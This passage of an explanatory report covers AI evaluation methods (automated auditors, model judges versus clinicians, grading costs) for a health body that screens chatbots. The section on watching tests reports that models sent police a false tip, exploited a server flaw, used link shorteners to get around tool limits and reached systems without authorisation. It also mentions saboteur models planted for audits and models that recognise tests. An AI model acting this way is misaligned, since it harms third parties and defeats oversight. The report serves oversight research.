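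*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also uses an auditor, but has it continue recordings of real coding sessions, so it doesn't have to invent the beginning.

### The circularity objection

In these tests, models invent the situations, play the people and mark the answers. If they share a blind spot, the results won't show it. Suppose language models generally underestimate the danger of a double dose of one blood-pressure medicine. The auditor model may never play a patient who took one. If it does, the chatbot may reassure the patient and the judge may approve that answer. The health body would see a good score either way. This worry is realistic because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

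The objection applies less to Petri than to Bloom, because people write Petri's seed instructions and can ask for a patient who took a double dose. Testers can also respond to it in three other ways, each of which helps with only part of the problem.

Using models from several companies exposes some biases, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models make. In Petri's pilot, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, which looks like self-preference. Averaging over five judges reduced the effect. Models also differ in the questions they write. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

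Testers can also try the tools on models with known faults, as Gupta and colleagues did with their quirks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published in January 2026, Anthropic went further by training models to sabotage the company openly, and found that its usual audits can catch them. Because researchers plant the fault, the right answer doesn't depend on any model's opinion. But such tests cover only faults that somebody thought to plant, and a model that conceals its sabotage would be harder to catch.

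Finally, people can check the judge's verdicts. In the UK institute's study, the judge flagged a small share of conversations as sabotage. People read some of these and found every one was a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge matched the human labels better when it scored one dimension per request instead of all at once. Both groups read only transcripts that a judge had already flagged, so neither could tell how many cases its judge had missed.

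These replies address false alarms much better than missed problems. If a chatbot helps a manic user empty a savings account, the transcript is evidence of a fault no matter who wrote the user's lines, and a nurse can confirm it in a few minutes. If the transcripts show no problems, the chatbot may be safe, or the auditor may never have tried a situation that would expose a fault.

### Why the scores are not real-world rates

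Petri's average scores depend on the mix of seed instructions. Suppose 20 of 200 instructions try to get a chatbot to deceive the user, and chatbot A deceives the user in half of those and chatbot B in a quarter. Their deception rates are 5% and 2.5%. If the tester adds 100 more instructions of the same kind, the rates rise to 20% and 10%, although neither chatbot has changed. A's rate is still twice B's, which is why Anthropic considers the relative scores informative and the absolute ones rarely useful.

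The auditor also tries much harder than most users would. It can roll back after each refusal and try again, and the judge considers every branch. Souly and colleagues therefore report how often a behaviour occurs in the last branch, in any branch, and on average across all branches. None of these figures is the rate among ordinary users, which would have to be measured on a representative sample of real conversations. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

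Even the rankings are reliable only under certain conditions. Meridian Labs advises testers to use the same rubric for every system they compare, and to discard or repeat failed audits before looking at the scores. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that the auditor invents different surroundings in each run, so two runs of the same instruction aren't easy to compare. A system that recognises more of the tests as tests may also rank too high, and Anthropic warned in the pilot that this could have lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behaviour.

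Bloom's rankings can change with its settings as well. Gupta and colleagues ranked several Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when choosing between options, and repeated the test while varying how much the model running it reasoned. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.38, where 1 means an identical order. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased at every setting, but the order of the others changed considerably. The health body could use such a test to pick out chatbots that do much worse than the rest, but it shouldn't use the results to tell patients that a chatbot gives harmful advice in 5% of conversations.

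## Where human review is still needed

The health body can't pay nurses to read everything its chatbots write, so it has to decide which grading it can leave to a model judge. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which experts and model judges graded the same work.

### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) covers a case very close to the health body's. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions they might ask while treating patients, and five AI models and some local clinicians answered them. Five judge models and six other clinicians, from a district hospital, then graded about 3,000 answers to 524 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, missing information, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

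Two clinicians scored each answer separately. If their scores differed by more than one point on any criterion, a third clinician led a discussion between them. The model judges got the same rubric and four examples of human scoring. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Compared with the clinicians |
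|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |
| All five judges, equal weights | 1 | Mixed |
| Panel with fitted weights | 5 | Mixed |

The last row overstates the panel's performance, because the researchers fitted the panel's weights to the same clinicians' scores they used to evaluate it. A tester without those scores would have had to use equal weights, and the equally weighted panel did worse than Claude alone.

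Matching the clinicians' average is also an easy test. If the clinicians give half the answers a 5 and half a 3, a judge that gives every answer a 4 matches their average exactly. On individual answers, kappa between a judge and a clinician averaged 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges apparently had much in common that the clinicians didn't share.

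Every judge failed at assessing demographic bias, meaning advice that varies unfairly with a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or wealth. The clinicians marked some answers down for it, while the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score. Averaging scores across a panel of five judges can't fix this, because all five make the same error. The judges' ignorance of Rwanda doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because they didn't fail in this way on the criterion about local conditions.

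Most of the judges gave longer answers higher scores despite instructions to ignore length. An increase of one standard deviation in answer length multiplied the odds of a higher score from Claude by 2.57 and from Gemini by 3.38, compared with 1.20 for the clinicians. Even the judge whose average scores were closest to the clinicians' therefore graded very differently from them.

Language also affected how closely the models' scores matched the clinicians'. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, but GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. A health body that serves patients in two languages should therefore check its judge in both.

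These judges date from 2025 and had fairly simple instructions. Williams and colleagues think that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might narrow the gap. The rubric may also have contributed to it, because a score from 1 to 5 for "logical reasoning" leaves much more to the grader's judgment than a yes-or-no question about specific content. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 of HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were yes-or-no questions of that kind.

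### The price and the faults of experts

The Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each answer they graded, while Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per answer. At those prices, grading all 500,000 answers would cost the health body about $4.6 million a month with clinicians and about $60,000 with Claude.

The cost of human review grows quickly once a chatbot is in use. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* considers a national service for Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. If each worker asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the clinicians were paid.

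Expert grading doesn't settle every question, either. The kappa of 0.32 between clinicians comes from scores they had already discussed, which never differed by more than a point. Kappa can be low in that situation if most answers get similar marks, so the clinicians didn't necessarily disagree seriously. But they couldn't resolve their differences on 18 questions, which the researchers dropped.

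The clinicians also gave higher scores to answers written by people. The odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as great for a human answer. For judge models grading their own model family, the largest odds ratio was 1.66, for Gemini. Williams and colleagues describe the clinicians' preference as bias, but the odds ratios alone can't show how much of it, or of the models' self-preference, came from better answers.

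Model judges have an advantage in repeatability. When they graded the same answers again, kappa between the two sets of scores averaged 0.90. A judge is therefore useful for detecting whether a chatbot has changed since last month, even on criteria where clinicians would have disagreed with its scores in both months.

### Choosing between research proposals

Judges did worse still on a task with no agreed grading method. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring the proposals alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

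For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one person, after the discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion favored the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked that proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing, and the other models weren't clearly better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

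The researchers' lead applies only to cases where someone had a firm opinion. One person's preference matched another's 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only where the person was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and those cases made up 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. When experts were unsure, their preferences were about as informative as a coin toss. The health body could therefore have nurses record how confident they are in each grade.

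Some of the models' errors look fixable. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models often decided on that basis anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs, though that is only about three pairs.

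A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. The objection is fair if the test is meant to show how good expert judgement can be, but it matters less if the aim is to replace quick expert feedback with a model's.

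Instructions can also change how critical a judge is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to assess 1,099 machine-learning proposals. On the part that experts had graded from the proposals alone, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound ones but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Its J, the measure used for correcting scores, rose from 0.05 (nearly useless) to 0.30 (weak).

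Models trail experts in only some parts of research. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show which proposals would have led to better research. A model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose points where it disagreed with them.

### When a person should decide

Human reviewers are sometimes needed for their local or unwritten knowledge. A nurse may know that a clinic is closed at weekends, or that patients in one district use the same word for two different medicines. If nurses can write such facts down, they can add them to the rubric for the judge model to apply. Human grading is still needed for anything they recognise in an answer but can't yet state as a criterion.

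Human review is also needed to catch rare, severe errors, because they hardly affect a judge's agreement rate. If 2 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, a judge that misses half of them can still agree with nurses 99.9% of the time.

Human review is also needed where the standard itself is contested. Baig and colleagues analysed why their researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23%, they expected different results, for example about how well a technique would work, and an experiment might settle that. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. No grader can discover the correct weights, so somebody responsible for the decision has to choose them. A model judge may then be able to apply them.

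The right approach is less clear when the system is stronger than its judge, because the system may also know more than the nurses. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the right answer. If so, asking more nurses for a quick opinion would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. The health body would do better to pay a specialist to check fewer answers against the medical literature.

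### Official advice on checking a grader

NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations (NIST AI 800-2), like the government network's, recommends that testers decide explicitly whether to automate grading. If they automate it, they should check the grader against human verdicts on a representative sample of the outputs it will grade.

The sample should be representative, with the usual mix of chatbots, languages and kinds of question, including the many mediocre answers on which judges and nurses are most likely to differ. If the health body's staff picked 50 answers that were obviously good or obviously bad, almost any judge would pass the check. The body should also look at each criterion separately, since a judge could do well on ten of the Rwandan criteria and still fail completely on demographic bias.

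A representative sample is poor at finding rare errors, however large it seems. If reviewers read n random answers and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3 / n

With 2,000 answers, this limit is 0.15%, so up to 750 of 500,000 answers a month could still be dangerous. To measure how many dangerous answers the judge misses, the nurses have to collect or write a separate set of them. They should keep the results from this set apart from the random sample, because mixing the two would distort the estimate of how often chatbots go wrong in general.

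### Watching the tests as they run

Graders usually look at a run after it has ended, which is too late to prevent damage done during the run. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for one of Anthropic's tests. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

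Haiku sent a tip to a police department, whose system marked it as spam. Haiku's instructions had prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

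Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases, some on US government websites. Claude submitted forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that normally required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

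Scores can hide how an AI system carried out a task. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and used it to complete its calculations. A grader that checked only the numbers could have given it full marks. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A person who knew the website could have supplied the missing information in advance.

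Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic uses on its released models. Testers often remove such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a test may need closer supervision than ordinary use.

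People reading transcripts could not have found all the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company identified a set of transcripts that the search had missed, also from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at three minutes each would have taken people 460,000 hours.

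Automated review was therefore necessary, but the first search was limited by the choice of transcripts to search. People have to decide what a monitor covers, question whether that coverage is complete, and act on what it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then find out what went wrong and whom to tell. US officials said in October that they now require AI companies to tell the people affected, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

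Prevention is simpler where possible. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company stopped running some public tests and moved others to offline versions. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a saved copy of a website doesn't behave exactly like the real one.

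The health body would face this problem if its chatbots could book appointments or order repeat prescriptions. It could test the chatbots on a copy of the pharmacy's system, after an engineer has checked that orders placed in the copy don't reach the real pharmacy. Someone with the authority to stop the test should also be on duty while it runs.

### A layered scheme for 1,000 chatbots

Suppose the health body wants to recommend only chatbots that give good answers at least 80% of the time. It doesn't need equally precise scores for all 1,000, because an error of several points wouldn't change the decision on a chatbot that scores 50% or 95%. Its nurses can spend most of their grading time on chatbots that score close to 80%, where their grades could affect the decision.

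The body could start by asking each chatbot 100 of the 500 questions, drawn at random. A program checks for empty answers, error messages and cut-off answers, and repeats those runs. The judge then grades the rest. The judge in the earlier example gives about 76% to a chatbot with 80% good answers, so a chatbot that deserves a place on the list will almost never score below 60%. Suppose 300 chatbots score below 60%, and the body drops them for the month.

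The other 700 answer the remaining 400 questions. The judge grades 380,000 answers for about $46,000. It also flags any answer that might be dangerous, and a nurse reads each of those. If the judge flags 1%, there are 3,800 to read.

Nurses also grade two random answers from every chatbot, including the 300 that the body dropped. These 2,000 grades show how often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones. If the nurses passed far more of the dropped chatbots' answers than the judge did, that would reveal a mistake in the first stage. The body should report only the nurses' findings on demographic bias and ignore the judge's. Two answers per chatbot are enough to estimate bias across all the chatbots, but not to score each one.

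Because the judge will miss some dangerous answers, nurses read every remaining chatbot's answers to five high-risk questions, such as the one about the double dose. This is still a weak check on any single chatbot, because one that gives dangerous advice on a tenth of such questions would answer all five safely 59% of the time. With five new questions every month, its chance of answering all of them safely for six months would be only about 4%.

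The experts spend most of their time on chatbots near the 80% line. Suppose 60 are so close that the decision is in doubt. Clinicians grade 200 random answers from each and combine these grades with the judge's verdicts on the other 300, which gives each score a margin of error of about 5 points.

| Stage | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge grades all answers | 380,000 | $46,000 |
| Nurses grade a random sample | 2,000 | $18,000 |
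| Nurses read answers flagged as dangerous | 3,800 | $35,000 |
| Nurses read answers to five high-risk questions | 3,500 | $32,000 |
| Clinicians review 60 borderline chatbots | 12,000 | $110,000 |
| Total | | $241,000 |

The total is about a nineteenth of the $4.6 million for full human review. It is based on the Rwandan prices of $9.17 and $0.12 per answer, and would be much higher in a country where clinicians earn more. The total depends most on the number of borderline chatbots. If there were 200 instead of 60, the clinicians' part alone would cost about $367,000.

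Some chatbots will still be within 5 points of the line after all this. The health body should decide in advance what to do with them. It could, for example, leave them off the list until another month's grades come in. If it waited to decide until it knew the names, it would be tempted to make exceptions for popular products.

The random sample should continue even when the judge seems to be working well. With 2,000 grades a month, a jump in the judge's false pass rate from 20% in March to 30% in April would stand out. The body could then hold off on new recommendations while nurses read the extra answers the judge passed, to find out whether the judge had changed or the chatbots had started making mistakes it failed to detect.
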